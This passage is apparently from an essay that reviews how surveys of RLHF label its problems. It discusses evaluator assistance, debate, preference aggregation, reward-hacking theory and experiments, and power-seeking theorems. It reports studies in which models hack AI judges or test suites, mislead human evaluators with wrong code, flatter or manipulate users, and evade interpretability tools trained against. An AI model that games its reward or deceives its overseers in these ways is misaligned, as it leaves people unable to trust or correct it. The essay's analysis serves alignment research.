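One remedy is to help the evaluators. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people and an AI fact-checker to judge 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. Individual people were right 75.1 per cent of the time, majority votes 80.6 per cent and the AI 87.7 per cent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3 per cent of the time and the AI 60.5 per cent. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent when people judged only those 280 sentences and the AI judged the rest, and to 91.3 per cent when people also saw the AI's search results and quotations, but not its verdict.

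Showing raters only the evidence helped them until they had gained practice. When Jain and colleagues also displayed the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, raters relied on the AI too much.

Another form of help is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. A single adviser arguing for one answer, which Carro and colleagues treat as a stand-in for ordinary RLHF feedback, did not improve accuracy. Weighted voting among several judges produced the highest accuracy, 65.3 per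 cent.

These gains are real, but one debate only raised people's accuracy from below the 50 per cent expected by chance to slightly above it, on questions where a developer would want to rely on the answer. AI critics also make mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that critics sometimes invent problems, and that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise even as they become better critics.

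The "fundamental" label holds up so far. All of these remedies keep a person as the judge and could be used within RLHF, and all leave a substantial rate of error. The studies don't measure how that error changes when a policy trains against the assisted evaluators for a long time. The Jain and Carro studies both tested people on fixed sets of material, whereas Casper and colleagues called the problem fundamental because of optimisation pressure.

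### Pooled comparisons as a vote

Casper and colleagues also gave the label "fundamental" to the problem that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society. They added that when preferences differ, "the majority wins", which is true when there are two answers but can be false when there are three or more.

Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when developers pool comparisons across "hidden contexts", a standard reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for every rival it beats on each ballot. A hidden context is anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the evaluator is.

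The argument is short. Let $p_{ab}$ be the share of all judgements in which answer $a$ beats answer $b$, and suppose that developers compare every pair equally often. Without a regulariser, the total pairwise loss is smallest when its slope with respect to every score is zero. For answer $a$, this means

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(\hat{r}(a) - \hat{r}(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p_{ab}.$$

The left side is the number of rivals that the reward model predicts $a$ will beat. The right side is the number it beats on average, which is its Borda count. Now add one half to each side, as if $a$ also competed against itself. The left side becomes $S(\hat{r}(a))$, where

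$$S(t) = \sum_{b} \sigma\big(t - \hat{r}(b)\big)$$

and the sum runs over all the answers. $S$ is the same function for every answer, and it rises as $t$ rises. An answer with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher score.

Suppose that 60 per cent of evaluators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. Answer B gets 0.4 against A and 1.0 against C, a total of 1.4. The reward model follows the Borda count, so it gives B the highest score even though a majority prefers A to either rival.

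B may be a sensible compromise, since everyone ranks it first or second, but A would have won if developers had never sampled C. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites an objection by Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig that RLHF, unlike an election, has no list of candidates settled in advance, because a language model can write an enormous range of answers and the model changes while the data come in. The developers' sampling therefore helps decide the result, probably without anyone intending it.

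The Borda count also largely ignores how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues compare it with expected utility, which averages an answer's value across contexts, whereas the Borda count averages the answer's percentile among the alternatives. If values follow a bell curve, an answer that rises from two to four standard deviations above the mean moves only from about the 97.7th percentile to the 99.997th. In their example, a few low-income students care a great deal about hearing of Pell Grants, US federal grants for students, and the reward model gives their wishes too little weight.

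Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a spread of scores for each answer, with a wide spread indicating that people disagree about it. They report that this reveals hidden context in chatbot data, and that avoiding answers with a high risk of a low score makes a model less vulnerable to jailbreaks. Developers can use the method to detect disagreement, but they still have to decide whose preferences to follow.

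Methods that model people individually can handle some disagreements better. In the example above, a chatbot that knows which group a user belongs to can give A to the first group and B to the second, so everyone gets their first choice. This would still be RLHF. No such method works when one decision has to serve both groups, such as whether to answer a request that one of them considers dangerous to everybody. OpenAI acknowledged after the GPT-4o rollback that no single default could suit 500 million users, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

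The label is therefore too broad. Differences in what people want for themselves look tractable because developers can make the reward depend on the user. Conflicts over shared decisions remain, but they are not specific to RLHF.

### Hacking a learned reward

The 2023 paper states in its main text that optimising an imperfect reward "leads to" reward hacking, but in Appendix B it states only that hacking "will always be a possibility". The mathematical result usually cited, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, supports the weaker claim in the appendix.

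Skalse and colleagues call a proxy reward hackable if some change of policy would raise its average while lowering the average of the true reward. They assume a fixed environment, and their main theorem covers every policy, including those that choose actions at random. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) summarise the result in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, trivial cases aside.

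An example shows how strict this is. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the substitute scores them 1, 0.5 and 0. Both rewards put the answers in the same order. One policy always gives the middle answer, and another gives the best answer 55 per cent of the time and the worst 45 per cent. The true reward favours the first policy by 0.60 to 0.55, while the substitute favours the second by 0.55 to 0.50. The substitute is therefore hackable, but a developer who optimised it fully would still get the best answer every time. The theorem shows that the two rewards can disagree about some policies, but it doesn't show that training will produce those policies. It also assumes that every policy is allowed. If developers choose from a finite list, unhackable substitutes with a different ranking can exist.

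Whether training does go wrong is a matter for experiment. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton replaced human evaluators with a large "gold" reward model, so that they could measure the supposed true reward at any time. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised against those. To measure how far a policy had moved from its starting point they used KL divergence, which is the average of the log ratio that the usual RLHF penalty multiplies by $\beta$. With $d$ as its square root, they fitted these curves for the gold reward:

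$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The first curve is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and the second is for reinforcement learning. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and differ between the two curves. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = a/2b$, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance.

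Gao and his co-authors could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of feedback. Aouad and colleagues propose one. Their model treats the rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. If the policy's KL divergence is at most $K$ and developers have $M$ comparisons, the average gain cannot exceed

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

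where $p$ is the fraction of answers relevant to a given prompt. There are two limits here. A policy that stays close to its starting point can't favour good answers very strongly, which gives the term in $K$. And $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, so the policy can only choose among those it has some evidence about. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows, which is where the logarithm comes from.

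Because of the logarithm, collecting more feedback does little to fix the problem. With 1,000 relevant comparisons ($pM = 1{,}000$), the ceiling set by the data is about 3.9 standard deviations. With a million it is about 5.4, so a thousandfold increase in feedback raises the ceiling by 38 per cent. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule using a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters, up to 300,000 comparisons, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their formula accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in performance.

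This supports the label, because better data reduces over-optimisation but never removes it, as Casper and colleagues said. However, both studies used another reward model as the "true" reward. They measured how far a small model's scores drift from a large one's, so they could not detect ways in which people's judgements may differ from both models' scores.

An AI judge can fail in the same way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker Gemini model accepted its answer. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. During training, the reward rose while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became unrelated to whether the answers were correct. They then trained the model to also act as a critic, rewarded for persuading the judge that the solution was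 wrong, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7 per cent with the critic, 72.6 per cent without it, and 77.3 per cent when a program checked the answers.

The critic raised peak accuracy, but it helped more by keeping accuracy steady through many further steps of training. Without it, accuracy declined after the peak, and a developer who lacked the correct answers would not have known when to stop.

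### Hacking an automatic check

Replacing the judge with a program removes the learned reward as a source of error, but the program can still be wrong. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment is an example, although they present it as RLHF. They had too little human data to train a reward model, so they rewarded any solution that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule to imitate their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

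The model learned to pass simple tests, and its wrong programs could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, even though it had never seen them. These programs were also harder to read, so the students relied even more on testing. In one case the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests and the starting model's passed 58.3 per cent, but only the starting model's failed the evaluator's first test.

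Nobody can list in advance where a learned reward model will make mistakes, but people can add tests for whatever a test suite leaves out. The full benchmark had about 34 tests per problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved at the task and misled people far less often. Where a thorough check exists, hacking of test suites seems a much more tractable problem than hacking of a learned reward.

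Automatic checks have a different weakness, because even a perfectly accurate reward does not guarantee that what the policy learns will carry over to new problems. Kenton and colleagues found a larger gap between rewards on training problems and on new problems when they trained with the answer-checking program than when they trained with the AI judge. The program also checked only the final answer, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning received full reward.

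### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Casper and colleagues label "optimal RL agents tend to seek power" a fundamental problem. The claim rests largely on theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They consider a simplified world with a finite number of states and define a state's power as the best result an agent could achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. They prove that in worlds with certain symmetries, the optimal policy for most reward functions is to move towards states that keep more options open.

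Suppose an agent can go left, to a single final state, or right, where it can choose among three others. If the values of the four states are independent draws from the same distribution, the best state is on the right three times out of four, so an optimal agent usually goes right. If the left state represents being switched off, the agent has a reason to avoid it under most reward functions.

"Most" refers to reward functions, and developers don't pick one at random. In the example, if they gave the left-hand state the highest reward, the optimal agent would go left. A reward model trained on people's judgements might likewise favour answers that accept correction, but the theorems don't show whether it will.

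They also describe optimal policies, which RLHF does not produce, because training is imperfect and the usual penalty deliberately keeps the policy close to its starting point. RLHF produces a network whose behaviours earned reward during training, rather than an agent that works out how to get as much reward as possible. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the argument to many non-optimal decision rules, provided that changing some parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes. That conclusion, too, is about most settings of the parameters. The model's surroundings also matter, because a model that answers one question and stops has few options to keep open, while one that acts over many steps with access to other software has more.

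Casper and colleagues mention sycophancy as a possible example of power-seeking in language models. The GPT-4o update shows that sycophancy is real, but flattery earns approval directly and need not give the model more options later. Williams and Carroll's models come closer to power-seeking, since they learned to influence vulnerable users. But the users' ratings rewarded the manipulation, and the result does not show a model gaining influence for later use. The theorems are sound, but they do not establish that RLHF makes language models seek power. Of the four fundamental labels considered here, power-seeking has the weakest support.

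### Adversarial attacks and lost variety

Casper and colleagues label adversarial attacks tractable because robust optimisation can address them. Kenton and colleagues' debate experiment included such an attack on a language model acting as judge. The critic earned reward by winning the judge's votes and had no access to the judge's internals. In early runs its criticisms grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues, in a similar experiment published at about the same time, found critics winning with spurious objections.

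Kenton and colleagues stopped the attack by penalising criticisms longer than a set limit of up to 150 words. This quick fix worked, though it also prevented the critic from explaining complicated mistakes. They never retrained the judge, so it was no more robust than before. Developers can restrict an attacker inside their own training run, but they have much less control over what the public types into a chatbot. The experiment doesn't test robust optimisation, so it cannot refute the label, but it shows how quickly a model under optimisation pressure finds a weakness in another model.

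Loss of variety looks more manageable, because it comes partly from the penalty constant $\beta$, which developers choose. A low $\beta$ magnifies even accidental differences between scores. Suppose two equally good answers start out equally likely, and noise gives one of them a score 0.1 higher. The ideal policy produces that answer about 2.7 times as often as the other with $\beta = 0.1$, but about 148 times as often with $\beta = 0.02$, which practically eliminates the other answer.

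Developers can raise $\beta$, though the model then learns less from the feedback. They can also use the remedy in Appendix B and train towards a chosen distribution, but they have to know which distribution they want. Casper and colleagues point out that less variety is sometimes better. A model that is 90 per cent sure the answer is yes should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" nine times out of ten and "no" the tenth.

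Reinforcement learning isn't the only cause of lost variety. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original question-answering experiment, the policy answered with the same letter about 98 per cent of the time. But Wen and colleagues' supervised model already answered B in 88.5 per cent of cases before any reinforcement learning, so changing the reinforcement learning would have fixed only a small part of the problem. The "tractable" label still fits lost variety better than it fits adversarial attacks, though the remedy has to cover the earlier stages of training too.

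### Successors to standard RLHF

Several newer methods drop part of the standard RLHF process. They solve a "fundamental" problem, rather than avoid it, only if they still count as RLHF.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It uses the formula for the ideal policy in reverse. If the ideal policy $\pi'$ is proportional to $\pi_\theta\, e^{\hat{r}/\beta}$, then

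$$\hat{r}(x) = \beta \log \frac{\pi'(x)}{\pi_\theta(x)} + c,$$

where $c$ is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The pairwise loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so $c$ cancels out and the loss becomes

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi'(x^+)}{\pi_\theta(x^+)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi'(x^-)}{\pi_\theta(x^-)}\right).$$

Developers can now train the policy directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model, because the policy's own probabilities imply a score for every answer.

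| Method | Who or what judges | Separate reward model | Reinforcement learning | Narrow definition of RLHF | Wide definition of RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | People | No | No | Outside | Inside |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI model | Optional | Yes | Outside, if the feedback must come directly from people | Outside, on the same condition |
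| Reinforcement learning with automatic checks | A program | No | Yes | Outside | Outside |

A developer who switches to DPO has left RLHF under Casper and colleagues' narrow definition, as the label seems to recommend, but still faces the same problems. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links reward hacking in RLHF to the policy generating its own outputs and receiving a learned reward for them. In standard DPO training the policy does neither, yet *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that DPO's results also deteriorate as the policy moves further from its starting point. DPO also minimises the same pairwise loss as reward-model training, so a sufficiently flexible policy will rank answers by their Borda count, as a reward model does.

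AI feedback replaces human judges with AI judges, which can also be misled. Kenton and colleagues' model learned to exploit its AI judge, and Carro and colleagues found that debate helps AI judges less reliably than it helps people. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, though the fall was not statistically significant. Casper and colleagues argue that AI feedback still depends on people, who write the judge's instructions and the text it learned from. If that counts as human feedback, AI feedback is a form of RLHF and the labels still apply to it.

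Automatic checks remove the need to persuade a judge, as long as the check is thorough, and they did best in Kenton and colleagues' comparison. But they only work where a program can test whether an answer is good.

Commercial training doesn't fit neatly into any row of the table. OpenAI says it trains the models in ChatGPT on examples of good answers, then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once, which reflect whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. Some of those signals may count as RLHF and others may not. The April 2025 failure seems to have come from the balance between them, and OpenAI could restore the earlier model without deciding what to call the method.

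## What other RLHF reviews call a limit

Casper and colleagues divided RLHF's problems into tractable and fundamental ones in their 2023 survey. Three other groups reviewed RLHF's problems over the next nine months. All three cite the survey, but none sorts problems by whether RLHF could solve them. They worry about many of the same difficulties but disagree about what kind of difficulty each one is, and therefore about what to do.

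### How the reviews sort problems

Kaufmann and colleagues write for people who build RLHF systems for robots and games as much as for chatbots. They concentrate on methods in which people keep giving feedback during training. Their chapters follow the training process, so each difficulty appears next to the techniques that reduce it. They describe the 2023 survey as an overview of open questions focused on security, governance and transparency, and do not mention its labels.

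Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) take a historical approach in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. They trace the origins of the ideas built into the reward models behind chatbots, which companies had rarely released or tested rigorously. Much of the mathematics comes from control theory, where an engineer can specify the best result exactly, such as a machine using as little energy as possible, but nobody can do this for a conversation. Lambert and colleagues therefore list the premises that RLHF inherited. Four are explicit: human preferences exist, they can all be measured, a higher reward means better behaviour, and an optimal solution exists. They add a fifth that is unstated but common in practice, that finite data are enough to find optimal solutions in complex environments.

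A false premise differs from an unsolved problem because a better algorithm would still rest on it. Replacing RLHF with another method may not remove the premise either. Direct preference optimisation, for example, still implies a numerical score for every answer, so it still assumes that preferences can be measured. Lambert and colleagues mainly want developers to open their reward models to scrutiny and report what values those models contain. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) also focuses on the reward model and its assumptions, starting from the question of how a method designed to master games could align language models with human goals.

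In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström and Methnani (2024) focus on limits in the goals of training. They argue that the goals developers commonly aim for, honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness, contain tensions and contradictions. One neglected trade-off they name is between user-friendliness and deception. A chatbot that sounds like a sympathetic friend may be pleasant to use partly because it gives a false impression of what it is. They criticise feedback from AI systems as well as from people, so replacing human judges with AI would not answer their objections.

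Anwar and colleagues look for obstacles to assurance, by which they mean any evidence that a system is safe or aligned. They call a challenge "foundational" if it obstructs such evidence, whether or not it can be solved. At one point they also call these challenges "fundamental", apparently using the two words interchangeably. They wrote mainly for junior researchers looking for a project, and each of their 200-odd questions is meant to be about the size of a thesis.

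Anwar and colleagues come close to the 2023 distinction in their chapter on trade-offs between safety and performance, where they ask whether the trade-offs are fundamental or whether better methods could overcome them. They report that Constitutional AI, in which a model judges outputs against written principles, improved on standard RLHF in both safety and performance, but that other researchers argue safety will require large sacrifices in performance. They leave the question open. Several of them, including Casper, had also co-written the 2023 survey, so they knew its labels. For the limits of RLHF, they only refer readers to the survey in a footnote, as a complementary discussion.

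### Human error

Kaufmann and colleagues attribute human error largely to psychology. People's choices depend on how a question is worded, what they saw earlier and how tired they are. Some preferences form only when people are asked about them.

Better instructions can bring labellers' judgments much closer to those of researchers. In an early project by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues, researchers choosing among four options agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, but with their paid labellers only 38 or 46 per cent of the time, depending on the task. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues later gave labellers detailed training and regular feedback, and agreement with the researchers reached 77 per cent. These percentages are not directly comparable, because Stiennon's labellers chose between two options, where guessing gives 50 per cent agreement instead of 25. On a scale from 0 for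 guessing to 1 for perfect agreement, the rise is from 0.17 or 0.28 to 0.54. Stiennon's researchers agreed with one another 73 per cent of the time (0.46 on the same scale). Since the labellers agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another, most of the remaining disagreement was probably not due to carelessness.

Developers can also build error into the reward model's training. A common approach adds a rationality coefficient, here called $k$, to the formula for pairwise comparisons:

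$$P(\text{evaluator prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(r_A-r_B)}}, \qquad k \ge 0.$$

The rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$ stand for how good the two answers are. With a gap of 0.8 in A's favour, an evaluator with $k = 1$ picks A 69 per cent of the time and one with $k = 3$ picks it 92 per cent of the time. An evaluator with $k = 0$ is guessing. Mistakes can be useful in this model because a fallible evaluator errs less often as the gap grows, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. A perfectly reliable evaluator would pick A every time, however small the gap. Measuring $k$ is difficult because doubling every reward and halving $k$ gives the same predictions, so developers need some test questions for which they already know the rewards.

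The formula can represent careless evaluators but not misled ones. Since $k$ can't be negative, the better answer must win at least half the time under the formula, but in Wen and colleagues' experiment some evaluators did worse than chance after RLHF. Kaufmann and colleagues discuss such cases separately. They mention a simulated agent whose learned behaviour looked right only from the evaluators' camera angle, and a finding that people favour assertive answers over factual ones because facts are hard to check unaided.

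One review concludes that RLHF "without assistance during feedback" can handle only tasks that people can judge reliably. Casper and colleagues call the same difficulty fundamental because human intelligence is limited. The two positions are compatible if assistance raises the limit without removing it, but developers could take the first as a reason to work on assistance and the second as a reason to look for another method.

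Anwar and colleagues come closest to the 2023 survey's division. They say developers can reduce ordinary evaluators' biases to some degree by studying them, designing better procedures and giving evaluators help from language models. They are more doubtful about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems on tasks that people cannot judge well, because most proposals break a hard task into easier pieces and most real tasks don't divide cleanly. Checking whether a method works is also hard, since it is needed where people struggle to tell good results from bad, and they call this a fundamental challenge. The 2023 survey likewise separates simple mistakes from tasks beyond human judgement, but the two papers share so many authors that their agreement is weak evidence that others saw the line in the same place.

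Lambert and colleagues question whether "error" is the right word. A person can be mistaken about a preference only if that preference is definite. The paper cites economists who hold that people have preferences about their own and other people's preferences, which makes any measurement depend on its setting. It also cites some who doubt that preferences exist at all. If those doubts are justified, more careful labelling makes the labels more consistent, but there may be no stable preference to measure.

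### Conflicting preferences

Kaufmann and colleagues describe two ways to model preferences when people disagree. Developers can learn one reward function for each person and combine them afterwards, or learn a single function for the group. The paper also describes a newer approach, Nash learning, which does not assume that one score can explain everybody's choices.

Suppose three equal groups rank three answers, the first as A, B, C, the second as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and a standard reward model rates all three answers equally. Nash learning instead looks for a policy whose answers people prefer to any other policy's at least half the time. Here that policy gives each answer a third of the time.

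The method can also change the result when preferences are not circular. In the previous section's example, with groups of 60 and 40 per cent, a standard reward model scores the compromise answer, B, highest. The Nash policy always gives A, because a majority prefers A to each rival. The larger group therefore gets its first choice and the smaller group its last. Removing the single reward function solves the mathematical problem of circular preferences, but here it makes the conflict between the groups worse.

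Lambert and colleagues say this conflict comes from combining two traditions. Reinforcement learning relies on a fixed reward for a given action, while people's preferences differ and change over time. They quote a 2018 claim by Jan Leike and colleagues that reward modelling is neutral between ethical outlooks, given enough feedback. In their view, that leaves the organisation that builds an application to decide whose preferences count and how much. Personalised models would still require someone to decide which personal values a model may adopt.

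Anwar and colleagues discuss whose values to encode under sociotechnical challenges rather than in their technical chapters, and treat it as a matter for society as a whole. They define alignment by the developer's intentions, so a model can be perfectly aligned in their sense while many of its users object to what it does. They acknowledge that the gap between developers and everyone else is very important. Casper and colleagues reach a similar view differently, by calling the problem a limit of alignment itself. None of the four groups expects better training methods alone to solve the problem.

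### Reward hacking

The reviews differ most over reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues present it as a reason to use RLHF, because handwritten rewards often have loopholes and human feedback is usually closer to what the designer wanted. They add that researchers dispute how much this helps, since an agent may learn to manipulate its teachers or exploit their mistakes.

They then list three remedies for over-optimising a reward model: updating it often with feedback on the policy's latest behaviour, making it more accurate (for instance by combining several models), and limiting how much the policy can change. Accuracy alone is not enough, because a reward model trained alongside one policy may fail when developers use it to train a new policy from scratch, as Lev McKinney and colleagues found. The first policy's behaviour determined which cases people labelled, and a new policy may produce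 cases that nobody labelled.

Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that a good policy often does not need a perfectly accurate reward model. The 2023 survey calls reward hacking fundamental because it remains possible as long as the reward model is imperfect. Both can be true, because an imperfect reward model may be good enough for an engineer who has to deliver a working robot but not for someone who must guarantee that a system will never exploit its reward.

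Lambert and colleagues consider reward hacking endemic to reinforcement learning and say RLHF exposes the public to it. When developers repeatedly retrain a popular model on its users' reactions, a flawed reward and a powerful optimiser can interact in complicated ways, and desired abilities may come and go between versions. Anwar and colleagues discuss reward hacking mainly as a risk of agents (language models that pursue goals over many steps) and group it with deception and power-seeking. On this view, the danger grows with the system's capabilities, whatever the training method.

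Of the reviews, the one by Kaufmann and colleagues has the most hopeful closing discussion. They call RLHF a field in its infancy, with unanswered questions and "inherent limitations", and conclude that it is ripe for progress both despite and because of them. They list several limitations, including reward models that learn what correlates with approval instead of what causes it, but don't say which are inherent.

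### Finetuning and interpretability described by one group

Anwar and colleagues cover both RLHF and mechanistic interpretability. They discuss RLHF under "safety finetuning", together with supervised training, AI feedback and methods for making a model forget. Because they group these methods together, it hardly matters whether a remedy still counts as RLHF.

They mainly worry that finetuning changes a model only on the surface. In one study they cite, it mainly affected the small fraction of words or word pieces connected with safety disclaimers and conversational style, and the effect was strongest near the start of the text. The evidence is mixed, since other work found that finetuning sometimes adds new abilities. But a little further training on harmful examples can undo the safety training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes the same point and adds that attackers can also prune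 neurons. Anwar and colleagues also found no existing technique for removing abilities that developers don't know about.

They do not call any of these limits of finetuning fundamental. In the chapter on interpretability, by contrast, "Fundamental Challenges" is a heading, with four entries:

- Researchers have to assume that a network's reasoning has a certain form, and the assumption may be wrong. Some popular methods for explaining a model's output provably can do no better than random guessing at inferring its behaviour.
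- A network may use concepts that people lack. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players, who struggled when a concept clashed with their own idea of good play.
- Tests flatter the methods. Several became popular on the strength of convincing case studies and later failed basic checks.
- A method may stop working once developers train a model against it. The unwanted behaviour can persist while the tool no longer detects it.

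The last of these is the interpretability version of reward hacking, because the model learns to score well on the measurement. Seven narrower challenges follow, each specific to one family of methods.

"Fundamental" here means that every interpretability method must deal with the problem. Such problems may still be solvable, and the authors propose research on all four. The word does not mark a more pessimistic chapter, because the authors are severe about both interpretability and finetuning. They write that mechanistic interpretability had explained at least 95 per cent of the variation in a model's behaviour only for toy problems, and that finetuning "can even actively reinforce" undesirable behaviour.

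The 2023 RLHF survey labels some problems "fundamental", while the 2025 interpretability review by Sharkey and colleagues does not. Anwar and colleagues use such a label for interpretability but not for RLHF, so the nature of the two areas does not explain the difference between the main lists. The authors' choices are a likelier explanation. They may even explain the contrast within Anwar and colleagues' document, which has many authors and chapters that can be read separately.

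The two chapters also depend on each other. Anwar and colleagues suggest that methods acting directly on a model's internal knowledge might remove unwanted abilities more thoroughly than finetuning does. To use those methods, researchers need to know which parts of the network to change, but the interpretability techniques meant to identify those parts are not yet reliable or easy to scale.

### The three problems compared

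*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) cites the 2023 survey and has the phrase "fundamental limitations" in its subtitle, but it may not use the survey's test for what counts as fundamental. All the RLHF reviews discussed here first appeared within a year of the survey, so they can't show whether reviewers in 2025 and 2026 adopted, revised or rejected its labels.

Only the first row of the table uses the authors' own labels. The labels in the other rows are interpretations based on where and how the authors discuss each problem.

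| Review | Human error | Conflicting preferences | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper and colleagues | Simple mistakes tractable; tasks too hard to judge and misleading policies fundamental | Fundamental, as a limit of alignment itself | Fundamental |
| Lambert and colleagues | A doubtful premise, since stable preferences may not exist | A result of reducing many people's wishes to one function | Endemic to reinforcement learning |
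| Kaufmann and colleagues | Partly reducible; a limit where people judge without assistance | A choice between models | A flaw of handwritten rewards that RLHF reduces but does not end |
| Anwar and colleagues | Partly reducible; overseeing very hard tasks a fundamental challenge | A question for society | A risk of goal-directed agents |

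## How interpretability lists grade their problems

Casper and colleagues grade each problem of RLHF by whether RLHF could solve it. Interpretability lists mostly grade problems by how long a project would take a beginner, which step of the research it belongs to, or what a solution would be good for. These grades help researchers plan their work, but they rarely show whether mechanistic interpretability can succeed at a given task.

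### Projects for newcomers

Nanda graded every problem in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, his list for newcomers, by difficulty and starred the ones that excited him most. The list has a post on each of nine areas: toy language models, circuits in real language models, networks trained on arithmetic, superposition, training dynamics, research techniques, image models, reinforcement learning, and the features that language models learn. Each post explains why the area matters, offers research advice and lists problems.

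| Grade | Kind of problem | Nanda's estimate of the time |
|---|---|---|
| A | Good for a beginner | A few days to two weeks, after some preparation |
| B | Open to a beginner, but a substantial project | At least several weeks |
| C | Harder or less clearly defined, and unsuitable as a first project | Often two to three months, as an internship |
| D | Ambitious, but only a rough idea | None, since the researcher must first plan the project |

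He called these grades very rough guesses and gave a range, such as B–C, to problems with both an easy and a hard version.

The introduction to the series describes an ungraded sample problem from each area, and two of them show what the scale measures. One uses Neuroscope, a website Nanda built that shows which passages of text most activate each neuron in several language models. The student picks a neuron from the middle layers of a large model, guesses what its passages have in common, and then tests the guess on new text. If the guess is that the neuron responds to numbers of people, "forty passengers" should activate it and "forty degrees" should not. Judging by Nanda's descriptions of the grades, this problem looks like an A.

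The other sample concerns tiny networks that Rohin Shah and colleagues trained to act in simple grid worlds. When their surroundings change slightly, the networks still act competently but pursue the wrong goal, for example by cutting down trees unsustainably fast. To find out why, the student has to locate whatever represents the trees inside the network, work out how it leads to the decision to cut, and change activations to test the explanation. Nanda then asks whether the student can predict from a new network's weights, before running it, that it will have the same fault. For this the student needs a warning sign that also appears in other networks, and nobody has said what it would look like. The prediction task looks like a C or a D.

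Neither grade reflects whether the problem has a solution. The neuron may respond to several unrelated things because of superposition, in which case two weeks of work will not find its single meaning. A project suitable for a beginner can therefore run into one of the field's deepest difficulties. Nanda also chose problems that newcomers could easily make progress on and left out many important ones that were less concrete, so the mix of grades is a poor measure of how hard the field is. Sharkey and colleagues later warned of a similar bias in published research on circuits, where researchers had deliberately picked tasks that were simple to study, giving a misleading impression of how hard other tasks would be.

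The list seems to have worked as a guide for newcomers. Jay Bailey turned it into the *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems in Interpretability*, which let readers sort the problems by difficulty and find collaborators. In *What I Would Do If I Wasn't at ARC Evals*, a researcher called the concrete projects supplied by Nanda and others a key reason for the field's popularity, and regretted that work on deceptive AI had no such list.

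### Projects from one research team

In 2024 Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published 45 project ideas, partly because Nanda's list was more than a year and a half old. Apollo's interpretability team had finished several projects and had more ideas than it could pursue. The team grouped the ideas by subject, though it had little confidence in the grouping, and named whoever had proposed each one. It warned that not every member considered every idea a high priority.

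Many of the ideas are small enough for a quick answer. For example, one team member suggested checking whether pairs of opposite latents occur in sparse autoencoders for language models. Each latent registers how far activations point in only one direction, so an autoencoder needs two opposite latents to represent a feature that runs in both directions, as a scale from cold to hot might. A commenter on Apollo Research's post checked an autoencoder with 256,000 latents, trained on GPT-4, and found that only 286 (about 0.1 per cent) had a nearly opposite partner. Few features in that model therefore seem to be split in this way.

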